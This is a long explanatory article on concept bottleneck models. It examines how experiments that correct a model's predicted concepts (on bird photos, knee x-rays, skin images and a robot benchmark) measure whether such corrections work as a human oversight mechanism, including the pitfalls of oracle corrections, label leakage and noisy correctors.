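# What concept intervention experiments show about concept bottlenecks as a human oversight mechanism

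## Concept bottleneck models and the claim that people can control them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two stages. It first uses an input, such as a photograph, to predict a list of named properties called concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". It then predicts the answer, such as the species of bird, using only this list, which is why the list is called a bottleneck. A person can overwrite a wrong value in the list and have the second stage compute its answer again. Researchers call this an intervention. An ordinary image classifier doesn't allow this because its inner layers hold thousands of unnamed numbers, and none of them is an entry for "black wing" that someone could change.

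Researchers built models of this kind to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before they were called concept bottleneck models, but networks trained directly from input to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple method that works with any modern network. The method resizes one of the network's layers to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty for each unit that disagrees with the annotated concept. They also ran the intervention experiments that later work builds on.

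### The two parts, on photographs of birds

The usual test case is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not selected for their knowledge of birds marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The marks are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are marked as having black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than 10 species have, which left the 112 that later papers commonly use as concepts. The "true" concept values of a photograph are therefore those of its species, which matters when a program copies them into the model as corrections.

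In symbols, the model is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the photograph and ŷ the predicted species. The concept encoder g turns x into 112 numbers, written ĉ, one for each concept. The label predictor f turns those 112 numbers into a score for each of the 200 species, and the highest score wins. (The hat marks a prediction; c without a hat is the annotated true value.) In Koh and colleagues' bird model, g is a large image network and f is a single linear layer. The score of a species is then just a weighted sum of the concept values, plus a constant. Nearly all the work of interpreting the image happens in g.

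Concept values can be hard or soft. A hard value is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. A soft value is a graded number, usually the probability that the concept is present. If g gives "black wing" a probability of 0.6 for one bird and 0.95 for another, a hard model passes 1 to f in both cases, while a soft model passes 0.6 and 0.95. Some soft models instead pass the logit, the unbounded raw score that a squashing function turns into a probability. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a soft value as the model's confidence that the concept is present. But a graded number can carry much more information than a yes or a no, and f can use any of it.

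There are three standard ways to train the two parts, and they differ in what f receives while it learns.

In independent training, f learns from the annotated true concepts, where every attribute is 0 or 1. When the model is in use, f instead receives g's predictions, which can be intermediate values such as 0.6.

In sequential training, the developers train g first, freeze it, and then train f on g's outputs. This lets f adapt to g's errors. For example, if g often confuses two beak shapes, f can learn to give beak shape less weight.

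In joint training, g and f learn together, and the training procedure minimises a single sum:

task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss is the penalty for naming the wrong species, the concept loss is the penalty for wrong concept values, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a 112-unit layer, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, f receives concept values that shift during training towards whatever helps name the species. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds.

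The training schemes respond differently to corrections, which Koh and colleagues attribute to what f learned from. A correction replaces a predicted value with a true one. An independently trained f learned from true values, but an f that learned from g's predictions has to handle inputs unlike those in its training.

### One correction, step by step

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing only its size from "medium" to "large" may change the model's answer from "crow" to "raven". Suppose the photograph shows a raven, f takes probabilities as input, and g has predicted the wrong size. The numbers in this example are invented.

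1. The encoder g turns the photograph into concept values. Among them are 0.8 for "medium" and 0.2 for "large". From the full list, f computes its scores, and "crow" comes out on top.
2. A person compares the list with the photograph and decides that the bird is large.
3. The person sets "large" to 1 and "medium" to 0. The two entries change together because they answer one question. Koh and colleagues group the CUB attributes in this way, so that one query about wing colour, say, settles every wing-colour entry at once.
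4. The label predictor f computes the species scores again from the edited list. The encoder g does not run again, and all the other concept values stay as they were, including any that went wrong for the same reason as the size.

With a linear f, the edit's effect is easy to work out. "Large" rose by 0.8, so raven gains on crow by 0.8 times the difference between the two species' weights for "large". "Medium" fell by 0.8, so crow also loses whatever advantage it had from that entry. If the total is bigger than crow's original lead, raven overtakes it. Because the person chooses only the concept values and the weights come from training, an edit that describes the bird correctly can still leave the answer unchanged or switch it to a third species.

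When f reads logits, as it does in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, no logit stands for "certainly true", because the probability approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Correcting a concept therefore requires choosing a value. For each concept, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logits that g produced across the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They call this ad hoc and suspect that it is part of why corrections helped these models less.

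An intervention can set a concept to any value. A correction is an intervention that sets a concept to its annotated true value. In most experiments, an oracle, which is a program with access to the dataset's annotations, supplies that value instead of a person. Besides repairing mistakes, an intervention can serve as something closer to a hint. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a radiologist who already knows that a knee has a bone spur could enter that fact before the model processes the x-ray.

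Koh and colleagues specify that they study changes to a predicted concept inside the model, not changes to the concept in the actual bird or patient. They give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Suppose arthritis causes swelling but swelling does not cause arthritis. Making a knee swell would then not give anyone arthritis. Swelling would still be good evidence of arthritis, so replacing a wrong swelling value with the right one could still improve the model's predicted grade. An intervention therefore shows what the model would predict given a particular concept value. If the model would have predicted a milder grade without the swelling, that result does not give a doctor a reason to treat the swelling.

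A list of named concepts often leaves out something the task needs, and two common variants of the basic design address this problem. A concept embedding model, proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes f a blend of them weighted by the concept's predicted probability. An intervention sets the weight to 1 or 0, so f receives only one of the two vectors. A hybrid model, which Mahinpei and colleagues examined, adds unnamed units to the bottleneck beside the named concepts, and training fills them with whatever else helps predict the answer.

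### The oversight claim

Koh and colleagues make the modest claim that domain experts could work with the model and "fix" concept values that look wrong. Besides the bird dataset, they used 36,369 knee x-ray observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, for which the model predicts ten clinical concepts, such as joint space narrowing, and then a four-level grade of severity. A radiologist might notice that what the model marked as a bone spur is only an image artefact and correct that entry, which can change the predicted grade. Koh and colleagues expect such corrections to be useful where the stakes are high, or where people find the concepts easier to judge than the answer, as when someone can see that a bird's wing is black but can't name the species.

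However, an oracle supplied the corrections in the experiment, and no radiologist took part. Koh and colleagues say the results only "hint" that a radiologist and a model together might beat either one alone, and that showing this would take more careful human studies.

Later papers tie the idea directly to oversight and regulation. In *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, a comment article in *Nature*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call CBMs well suited to compliance with the European Union's AI Act because their transparency is "specifically designed to facilitate human oversight". In their example, a hospital team is deciding how to treat a cancer patient. If the model gets the tumour stage wrong, the team sees the mistake and knows not to rely on the prediction. The team can also correct the stage, and the model then revises its overall prediction. A readable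 concept list that shows the mistake is enough to warn the team, but correcting the stage helps only if it actually improves the model's prediction.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, include success in their description of the method, in which an overseer updates the concepts that are wrong, "resulting in an improved task prediction". Most of the paper is about why this can fail. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent and most careful version of the claim. It presents concepts as an interface through which a human overseer can intervene on the model's reasoning, and adds that for meaningful oversight, interventions should have "predictable and beneficial effects". Banerji is an author of all three papers, so this stricter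 test comes from someone who has argued for CBMs in print.

The legal standard behind much of this is Article 14 of the AI Act. The European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and intervene or stop the system.

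These duties do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. Article 14 does not mention concepts or require that people be able to correct a model's intermediate values. An overseer can ignore the output of any classifier, or switch it off. A CBM might also let the overseer see more clearly why the output is wrong, and repair it.

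### What a reliable control requires

Adding an edit box to a list of concepts is easy, but an overseer can rely on it as a control only if four conditions hold. Each condition can fail on its own, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. The edited value means to f what it means to the person. When someone sets "black wing" to 1, f should respond as it would to the fact that the wing is black, and to nothing else. Training does not guarantee this, because f will use anything in the number that helps to predict the species. Koh and colleagues say that valid interventions depend on the predicted concepts lining up with the true ones, and they estimate this by concept accuracy. But accuracy only checks that a value falls on the right side of a threshold, and two models with equal accuracy can pack very different amounts of extra information into their values.

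2. The edits that people would really make improve the answer. Correcting all 112 bird attributes is a job for an oracle. Verghese and colleagues note that some models have hundreds of concepts, and that an overseer will probably check the few that seem relevant and leave the others as they are, mistakes included. A model that does well after a full correction might still do worse after three edits.

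3. People can tell what to edit. An oracle has the true value of every concept. A person has to notice which entries are wrong and know what they should be, perhaps with the model's own guesses already on the screen. The CUB crowdworkers had an easier job, since they only had to describe what was in the picture, and they still disagreed about red and rufous.

4. The answer depends on what people can edit. Koh and colleagues contrast the CBM with a network that predicts the concepts and the species side by side from the same image. Its concept list could be entirely accurate, and overwriting every entry would do nothing to the predicted species. A strict CBM avoids this by construction, because f receives only the concepts. The guarantee weakens as soon as a designer adds unnamed units or a direct path from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues suggest such a path for cases where the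 concept list is incomplete, with a warning attached: it may carry its own version of the very concept that the person has just corrected.

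## Measuring how much accuracy corrections restore

Most of the evidence that people can control a CBM comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers take a trained model and a set of test inputs, let the oracle correct some of the concepts, and recompute the answers. They repeat this with more and more concepts and plot the model's accuracy or error at each step as an intervention curve. The left end of the curve shows the model's performance without corrections. At the right end, f receives all the true concepts, so in a strict CBM the photograph or x-ray no longer affects the answer.

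The procedure has changed little since 2020. The experiments in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) correct randomly chosen groups of concepts, average the results over five repeats and check whether accuracy rises steadily. Those in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) track error against the percentage of concepts corrected. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes the policy for picking which concept to correct from the strategy for setting its new value. Every such experiment involves both choices, and either can change the curve for the same model.

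### The founding experiments

Koh and colleagues plotted intervention curves for both of their tasks. On the knee x-rays, where the severity grade runs from 0 to 3, they measured the model's error as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. RMSE gives large misses more weight than small ones. To choose the order of corrections, they corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in held-out x-rays and ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. They used the same order for every test knee.

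Before any correction, the independent, sequential and joint models had errors between 0.418 and 0.435, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. The ranking put the most useful concepts first, so this early drop reflects a well-informed choice of which concepts to correct as well as how the model responds to corrections.

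On the bird photographs, the oracle corrected the attributes one group at a time, in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after it had corrected several groups. Koh and colleagues point out that many of the groups were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

In both tasks, corrections helped the independent model most. It started with the highest x-ray error of the three models but had the lowest once all ten concepts were corrected. The joint bird model was the most accurate of the three without corrections, with a species error of 19.9% against 24.0% for the independent model, but corrections did not improve it. When f reads logits, percentiles stand in for 0 and 1. To test whether this substitution was the cause, Koh and colleagues trained another joint model that passed probabilities to f, so the oracle could enter 0 or 1 directly. Corrections worked better on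 this model, but its error without them was higher, at 22.4%.

### Why the training of f matters

Part of the explanation is the values f was trained on. Only an independently trained f was trained on inputs like a corrected list. If a sequentially trained f has learned to discount a concept that g often gets wrong, it will also discount the correct value when the oracle supplies it.

In a joint model, g's outputs can drift away from the annotated scale. In a hypothetical case where a knee's grade always equals the value of one concept, and the penalty for wrong concept values is weak, training could produce a g that outputs half the true value and an f that doubles it. This model grades every knee correctly, but when the oracle replaces a 1 with the true value, 2, f returns 4 instead of 2.

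Koh and colleagues tested a model with such a weak penalty. Their main joint model for x-rays gave the concept loss a weight λ of 1. In a comparison model they set λ to 0.01, which put fitting the grade far ahead of fitting the concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. (The joint bird model also used 0.01, but the losses in the two tasks are on different scales, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

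The training values can't be the whole explanation, though. In the x-ray models, f was a small three-layer network, and when Koh and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, corrections helped less. This happened even with independent training, where both versions of f had learned from true concepts, and even though the models were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. One possible explanation is that the grade is not a weighted sum of the concepts, so a linear f would misgrade some knees even if every concept value were correct.

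Task accuracy and concept accuracy together do not determine how well corrections to a concept bottleneck model will work, so developers who want to claim that people can correct a model have to measure the effect of corrections directly.

### Choosing which concept to correct

In the independent and sequential bird models, g gets 3.4% of concept values wrong, or just under four of the 112 for an average photograph. Most corrections made in a random order therefore only confirm values that were already right. The horizontal axis of an intervention curve shows the number of concepts checked, which can be many times the number of mistakes fixed.

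A better order can make the curve much steeper. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, needed 43 corrections in random order to halve the species error on CUB. When they began with the concepts about which the model was least certain, they needed only 12. Their uncertainty score for concept i is the entropy of its predicted probability ĉᵢ:

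uncertainty = −ĉᵢ log ĉᵢ − (1 − ĉᵢ) log(1 − ĉᵢ)

The score peaks at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so a concept at 0.55 comes up for checking before one at 0.9. It doesn't take into account whether f makes any use of the concept. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried a score for the expected change in the answer:

expected change = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with concept i set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with concept i set to 1 ‖ ŷ)

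Here ŷ is the model's probabilities for all the possible answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The program sets the concept to 0 and then to 1, measures how much ŷ changes each time, and weights the two results by the probability g assigns to each value. A concept that has no effect on f's output scores zero, however uncertain g's prediction of it is. The calculation takes two extra runs of f per concept, but g, which is usually much larger, runs only once.

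The advantage of a good order depends on the data and on whether the oracle corrects attributes individually or in groups. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty, a much smaller difference than 43 against 12 for individual attributes. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images, expected change was the best score they could compute without knowing the true values, but its lead over random order was smaller than on CUB. They also found that sharing a budget across a batch of images, and spending it on the most uncertain concepts anywhere in the batch, worked better than giving every image the same number of corrections.

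A program can compute these scores without knowing the true concept values and use them to show a person where to look first. But the scores can miss confident mistakes. If g gives "black wing" a probability of 0.99 and the wing is brown, the uncertainty score puts that entry near the bottom of the list. Shin and colleagues also ranked concepts by their actual error, which requires knowing the true values, and this worked exceptionally well on every dataset.

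Later work has not found a single best order for correcting concepts. Koh and colleagues had suggested choosing the concept with the largest expected information gain, the one whose true value should most reduce the model's uncertainty about the answer. Shin and colleagues found that such a score could do worse than random order with sequentially or jointly trained models. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports better results with it. That comparison includes a stochastic CBM, in which correcting one concept also shifts the estimates for related ones, as when a black crown makes a black throat more likely. The table gives the stochastic CBM's accuracy after five corrections on CUB and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

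| Order of corrections | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Random | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Most uncertain first | 87.9% | 71.4% |
| Largest expected information gain | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Choosing which concepts to correct by uncertainty works best on the bird dataset. Choosing by information gain works best on CIFAR-10, where five random corrections left the model less accurate than none. Park attributes early drops in this model's accuracy to the way it updates the concepts that nobody has corrected.

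Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a set of small decision trees to imitate f, then ranked combinations of up to three concepts by how much their contributions varied between the possible answers. On CUB, and on a version of it with different backgrounds in training and testing, correcting the top-ranked combinations raised accuracy faster than choosing at random or using a ranking based on linear weights. On news articles and restaurant reviews, the linear ranking did worse than random choices.

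The text experiments also can't measure how many right answers corrections would have made wrong, because Shen and colleagues annotated only texts that the model had misclassified. They counted how many rounds of correction it took to flip each answer to the right one, which can show how many wrong answers corrections repair.

### Repaired answers and broken answers

An overseer usually doesn't know which of the model's answers are wrong, so some interventions will fall on cases that the model already had right. Let a be the model's starting accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that an intervention repairs, and b the share of its right answers that the same intervention breaks. Then

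change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × b

The gross gain is the first product, and the net gain is the first product minus the second. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report both r and b in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built a CBM on top of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and tested it on CUB and on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories. A language model wrote the concepts, 370 for CUB's birds and 4,751 for ImageNet.

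Shi and colleagues' main intervention adds a fixed amount to the value of every concept that the labels mark as present and leaves the other values unchanged, so it is not strictly a correction. At full strength, the amount is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values. They also tried half and double that strength, and a full correction that replaced every value with its label, 1 or 0.

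| Intervention | Accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB: none | 76.46% | – | – | – |
| CUB: half strength | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% | +388 |
| CUB: full strength | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% | +44 |
| CUB: double strength | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% | −273 |
| CUB: all values replaced | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% | −1,032 |
| ImageNet: none | 81.74% | – | – | – |
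| ImageNet: half strength | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% | +2,660 |
| ImageNet: full strength | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% | +1,474 |
| ImageNet: double strength | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% | −2,240 |
| ImageNet: all values replaced | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% | −16,162 |

At half strength, the intervention corrected about 828 wrong answers on CUB's 5,794 test images but made about 440 right answers wrong, which accounts for the net gain of 388. On ImageNet, it corrected a smaller share of the wrong answers (about 3,750) but also made a much smaller share of the right answers wrong (about 1,090).

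The share of errors repaired is a poor guide on its own because it leaves out the right answers that corrections turn wrong. Replacing all the values on CUB repaired more than half of the model's errors, but accuracy fell by almost 18 points. Stronger pushes on CUB repaired hardly any more errors than the mild one and turned up to two and a half times as many right answers wrong.

The formula also shows that, if the rates of repair and damage stay fixed, an intervention helps less the more accurate the model already is. Suppose an intervention on another model repaired 60.67% of errors and broke 9.92% of right answers, the same rates as the mild intervention on CUB. It would raise accuracy only if the model started below about 86%. A model that started at 95% would drop to about 89%, because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose.

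Shi and colleagues argue that full replacement performed poorly because of how it works, not because their concepts are bad. It discards the graded strengths the model relies on, they say, gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and treats a concept as absent whenever the automatic labelling missed it. A human check of ImageNet labels gives the last point some support. Among concepts that the model rated highly but the automatic labelling had never covered, people judged 72.9% to be present in the picture. Many of the corrections to 0 were therefore probably wrong.

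To test whether the meaning of the concepts mattered, Shi and colleagues shuffled the match between labels and concepts, so that each image received the same number of increases but on the wrong concepts. At half strength, accuracy on CUB fell to 53.54%, compared with 83.16% for the real intervention and 76.46% for no intervention. On ImageNet, the shuffled version reached 81.08%, slightly below accuracy without intervention. The gain therefore depends on which concepts the intervention raises.

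However, the labels may explain part of the gain. They come from an object detector that searches each image only for concepts listed under the image's true class, so raising the concepts it finds may also give the model a clue to the answer. In a separate ImageNet test, Shi and colleagues deleted every concept outside the list that the detector had searched for, without using information about which listed concepts were present. This raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as the intervention did. The shuffled control can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling scrambles the clue along with the meaning. A better control would raise random concepts from the true class's list.

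### What an intervention curve has to report

A rise in accuracy means little without the starting and final accuracies and a baseline to compare them with. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses the accuracy of an ordinary network on the same task as its baseline. In its benchmark, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts, and the ordinary network gets 88% right. Correcting every concept raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when the model used the concepts that determine the type, and from 77.6% to 85.7% when it used a list that annotators might plausibly have drawn up from a sample of robots. The second rise is slightly larger, but the corrected model is still less accurate than the ordinary network, which needs no corrections.

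The slope of the accuracy curve shows how much of the gain comes from the number of edits a person would make. In the robot task with the right concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues raised accuracy to 91.8% by correcting a single concept, which they chose by how strongly the answer responds to a change in each concept. Checking the rest added almost nothing.

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the average accuracy over all steps. This average can hide differences in the first few steps, which matter most because an overseer would make only a few corrections. On CUB, Park reports an average of 99.3% for the paper's proposed latent class model and 96.0% for a CBM with hard concepts. After five corrections, the accuracies are 96.9% and 76.8%, a gap of 20 points. The gap between the averages is only about three points because both models are close to perfect for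 most of the 112 steps.

Accuracy can also fall as more concepts are corrected. Park tested a label-free CBM on CIFAR-10. This type of CBM learns its concepts from automatic image–text scores instead of human annotations. Correcting ten of the model's 143 concepts in random order lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.1%, and correcting 50 lowered it to 77.8%.

Even when accuracy rises with each step of corrections, a study should also count the right answers that become wrong. The curves in Koh and colleagues, Shin and colleagues, and Park show only the net change, so a step that improves ten answers and worsens nine looks the same as one that improves one answer and leaves the rest unchanged. The difference matters a great deal to a doctor whose patient is among the nine.

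Finally, a curve needs a control intervention that changes the values in the same way but adds no knowledge. The shuffled labels of Shi and colleagues are one such control. Skirzyński and colleagues instead round each of the model's own predictions to 0 or 1 and enter the result as if it were a correction. A concept at 0.8 becomes 1, which gives the model no new information. With concept lists that human annotators could have produced, true values helped every type of model more than its own rounded predictions did. With lists that software had written or labelled, true values and rounded predictions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so most of the loss came from overwriting the soft values, whether or not the new values were true.

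## Checking what the simulated corrections assume

An oracle copies its corrections from the dataset's annotations, while a human overseer sees only the photograph or x-ray. If the annotations contain information that nobody could get from the image, the experiment overstates what a person could achieve.

### Labels that identify the species

Because of the majority vote on CUB, every photograph of a given species gets the same full set of corrections, and that set identifies the species if no other species shares it. An independently trained f has learned from only 200 different lists of concept values, each paired with its species. When the oracle corrects every concept of a test photograph, f receives one of those 200 lists. Even though the photograph is new, f was trained on that exact list with the correct species.

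Shin and colleagues reduced the error on CUB to 0% by correcting every concept. This shows that the species-level concept lists are distinct and that f has learned them, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if someone described the bird in front of them. Koh and colleagues call their own bird results "still optimistic" for this reason, and because the oracle never makes a mistake.

Without the vote, the results are much worse. When Shin and colleagues trained and corrected CUB models with the labels of each individual photograph, corrections in random order or in order of uncertainty didn't reduce the classification error. Even when they fixed the largest concept errors first, which requires knowing the true values, the classification error started to rise after about ten corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues had more success with the crowdworkers' raw labels, but in a single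 training run on 25 of the 200 species, which is a far easier task than telling all 200 apart. Correcting up to ten attributes raised accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.5%, while correcting all 312 raised it to 70.6%.

The raw labels probably understate what a careful observer could do, because the crowdworkers were not bird experts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) finds that the species-level labels, which are set by majority vote, erase real differences within a species, such as those between the sexes, while the raw labels of individual photographs are noisy and miss graded visual evidence. A competent birder would presumably do better than the raw labels and worse than the species-level ones.

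### When the true value gives the wrong answer

Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. After the vote, every black tern is labelled as having black underparts, and f learns that rule. Shin and colleagues found that the model tends to classify the white-bellied birds correctly only when their underparts are set to black, so someone who looks at the picture and enters "white" can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

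The oracle avoids this problem because it also enters "black". That counts as a correction in the experiment, even though it makes the description of the bird false. Shin and colleagues worry about the same effect in models that classify people, and imagine one that predicts occupations and has race among its concepts. If most physicians in the data are white, majority voting labels every physician as white, and the model might identify an Asian person as a physician only if someone records the wrong race. They admit that the example is somewhat exaggerated, but the mechanism is the same as for the terns.

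### Parts that the photograph does not show

Shin and colleagues also ran a test in which corrections should have had no effect. They used only CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, and "corrected" the concepts anyway. The error rose with each step, to more than seven times its starting level.

The cause was a fault in the correction rule, which set the concepts for a part of the bird to 0 when that part was out of view. If a black tern's wings are hidden, for example, the rule changes "black wing" from 1 to 0, and f then computes its output as if the wings were not black. The model had inferred the right value from the rest of the bird, and the program overwrote it with a false one. The sevenfold rise is therefore not evidence that true corrections do harm.

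It isn't clear which rule the original experiments used. In their main text, Koh and colleagues say they replaced a value only if the concept was visible in the image. In the appendix, they say they set a concept's value to 0 if the concept was not visible, which is the rule Shin and colleagues criticize. If the experiments followed the appendix, the original bird curves may understate the benefit of corrections.

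An oracle could also fill in the species' usual value for a hidden wing. That would avoid the false zeros, but an overseer could do it only if they already knew the species. Leaving the model's prediction alone is the only one of the three rules that a person could follow without guessing or knowing the species.

### A dataset without species-level labels

SkinCon is closer to what an overseer would face. Experts labeled each of its 3,230 photographs of skin disease for signs such as plaques. Shin and colleagues used the 22 concepts that appear in at least 50 images, and trained models to predict whether the condition is benign or malignant. Because one class makes up 87% of the data, they averaged the error rates of the two classes. On this measure, a model that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%.

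On SkinCon, the error was still around 29% after the oracle had corrected all 22 concepts. With sequential or joint training, corrections made the SkinCon models worse. We can't attribute the gap between 0% on CUB and 29% on SkinCon to labelling alone, because the two tasks differ in many ways and 22 signs may not be enough to tell whether a lesion is malignant. But Shin and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could vary one property at a time. Error was higher, both before and after correction, when concept values varied more within a class, and majority voting removes this variation from CUB.

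### Corrections derived from the answer

In some experiments, researchers choose the correction by looking up the right answer. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of concepts with text. A multimodal language model writes several captions for an image, a program removes any class names, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. To find each class's concepts, the researchers searched the training captions for phrases whose removal most lowers the classifier's score for that class.

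The intervention used test images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong and added the top-ranked concept of the true class to each image's caption.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

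Cagliyan and colleagues describe this as human intervention, but nobody had to look at an image. The program needed the true class to pick the phrase, and anyone who knows the true class doesn't need the classifier. The phrase might not be true of the photograph. The correction was also likely to work, because phrases that raise the true class's score rank higher.

The experiment shows that the classifier responds to its text, which is necessary for a person's edits to have any effect. But the net gain is only about a quarter to a third of the original errors, even with a hint taken from the answer. In a better test, people who don't know the class would rewrite the caption. Adding the top phrase of a similar but wrong class would show how easily a mistaken edit misleads the classifier.

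The knee x-rays have a less obvious version of this problem. Radiologists assessed bone spurs and most other signs only in people who had at some point reached grade 2, the usual threshold for arthritis, in at least one knee. (The original scale runs from 0 to 4; Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades.) For everyone else, the dataset Koh and colleagues used has zeros for eight of the ten concepts. These zeros come from the person's grades, not from a reading of the concepts, so an oracle that enters them also passes on information about the answer, even though the zeros may well be right for most of these knees.

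The knee corrections are more realistic than the bird ones in another respect. They describe individual x-rays, and most of the values that radiologists did record come from a single reader, as they would if one radiologist oversaw the model.

### Correctors that make mistakes

Real annotations make it hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept-based models since 2020 used CUB, and that at least six of the ten most common datasets in those papers have noisy concept labels. In their robot benchmark, a known rule determines each robot's type, so every label is exact and the researchers can set how accurate the corrector is.

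The experiment compared three correctors. The first is always right. The second is a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept. The third is a language model that is given a sharper picture of the robot than the CBM receives and also gets about 80% of concepts right overall. The program intervened only when a correction was reasonably likely to change the robot's predicted type. The table shows accuracy for a standard CBM that uses the right concepts and starts at 84.5% before any corrections.

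| Corrector | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers about knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers about knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

With the simulated expert, the first correction helps most and later ones undo part of the gain, because the expert sometimes replaces a correct value with a wrong one. On CUB the expert has even less room to improve on the model, which gets only about four of 112 concepts wrong. A person who is right 95% of the time and fills in the whole list, ignoring the predictions, would make between five and six mistakes.

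The last two rows show why the expert and the language model get such different results despite similar average accuracy. The CBM can do no better than chance at detecting whether a robot has knees, so this concept most often needs correcting. The language model is also at chance on knees. Swapping the two correctors' answers on this one concept swaps their results. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value to the CBM, which depends on whether the corrector is right about the concepts the CBM gets wrong.

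Even a perfect corrector can only correct the concepts on the list. In another version of the task, the list names six foot shapes, but ten appear among the test robots. For a robot with one of the other four, the correct value for all six entries is "absent", so the entries don't show whether its feet are pointed, which its type depends on. After a full correction, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

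The simulated corrections also take no human time. From the times recorded when crowdworkers annotated CUB, Shin and colleagues estimate that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept. Checking all 112 would take over a minute per photograph, while the model predicts in about a fiftieth of a second.

### Noise in the training labels

Wrong labels in training can also damage f before anyone makes a correction. Park, Mun and colleagues (*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) flipped a share of the concept labels used to train CUB models, then corrected the trained models' concept predictions. With clean training labels, a full correction brought accuracy to 99.8%. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, it brought accuracy to 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4%. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached 53.1%, below the 74.3% that the clean model reached without corrections.

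By that point f itself had learned the wrong weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, concepts that had mattered in the clean model, such as "grey back", had lost most of their influence, and irrelevant ones had gained influence. Entering correct concept values doesn't help much if f weights them wrongly. Noise also made the models more sensitive to bad corrections. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered a few wrong values, the clean model lost little accuracy, but the noisy models lost accuracy quickly.

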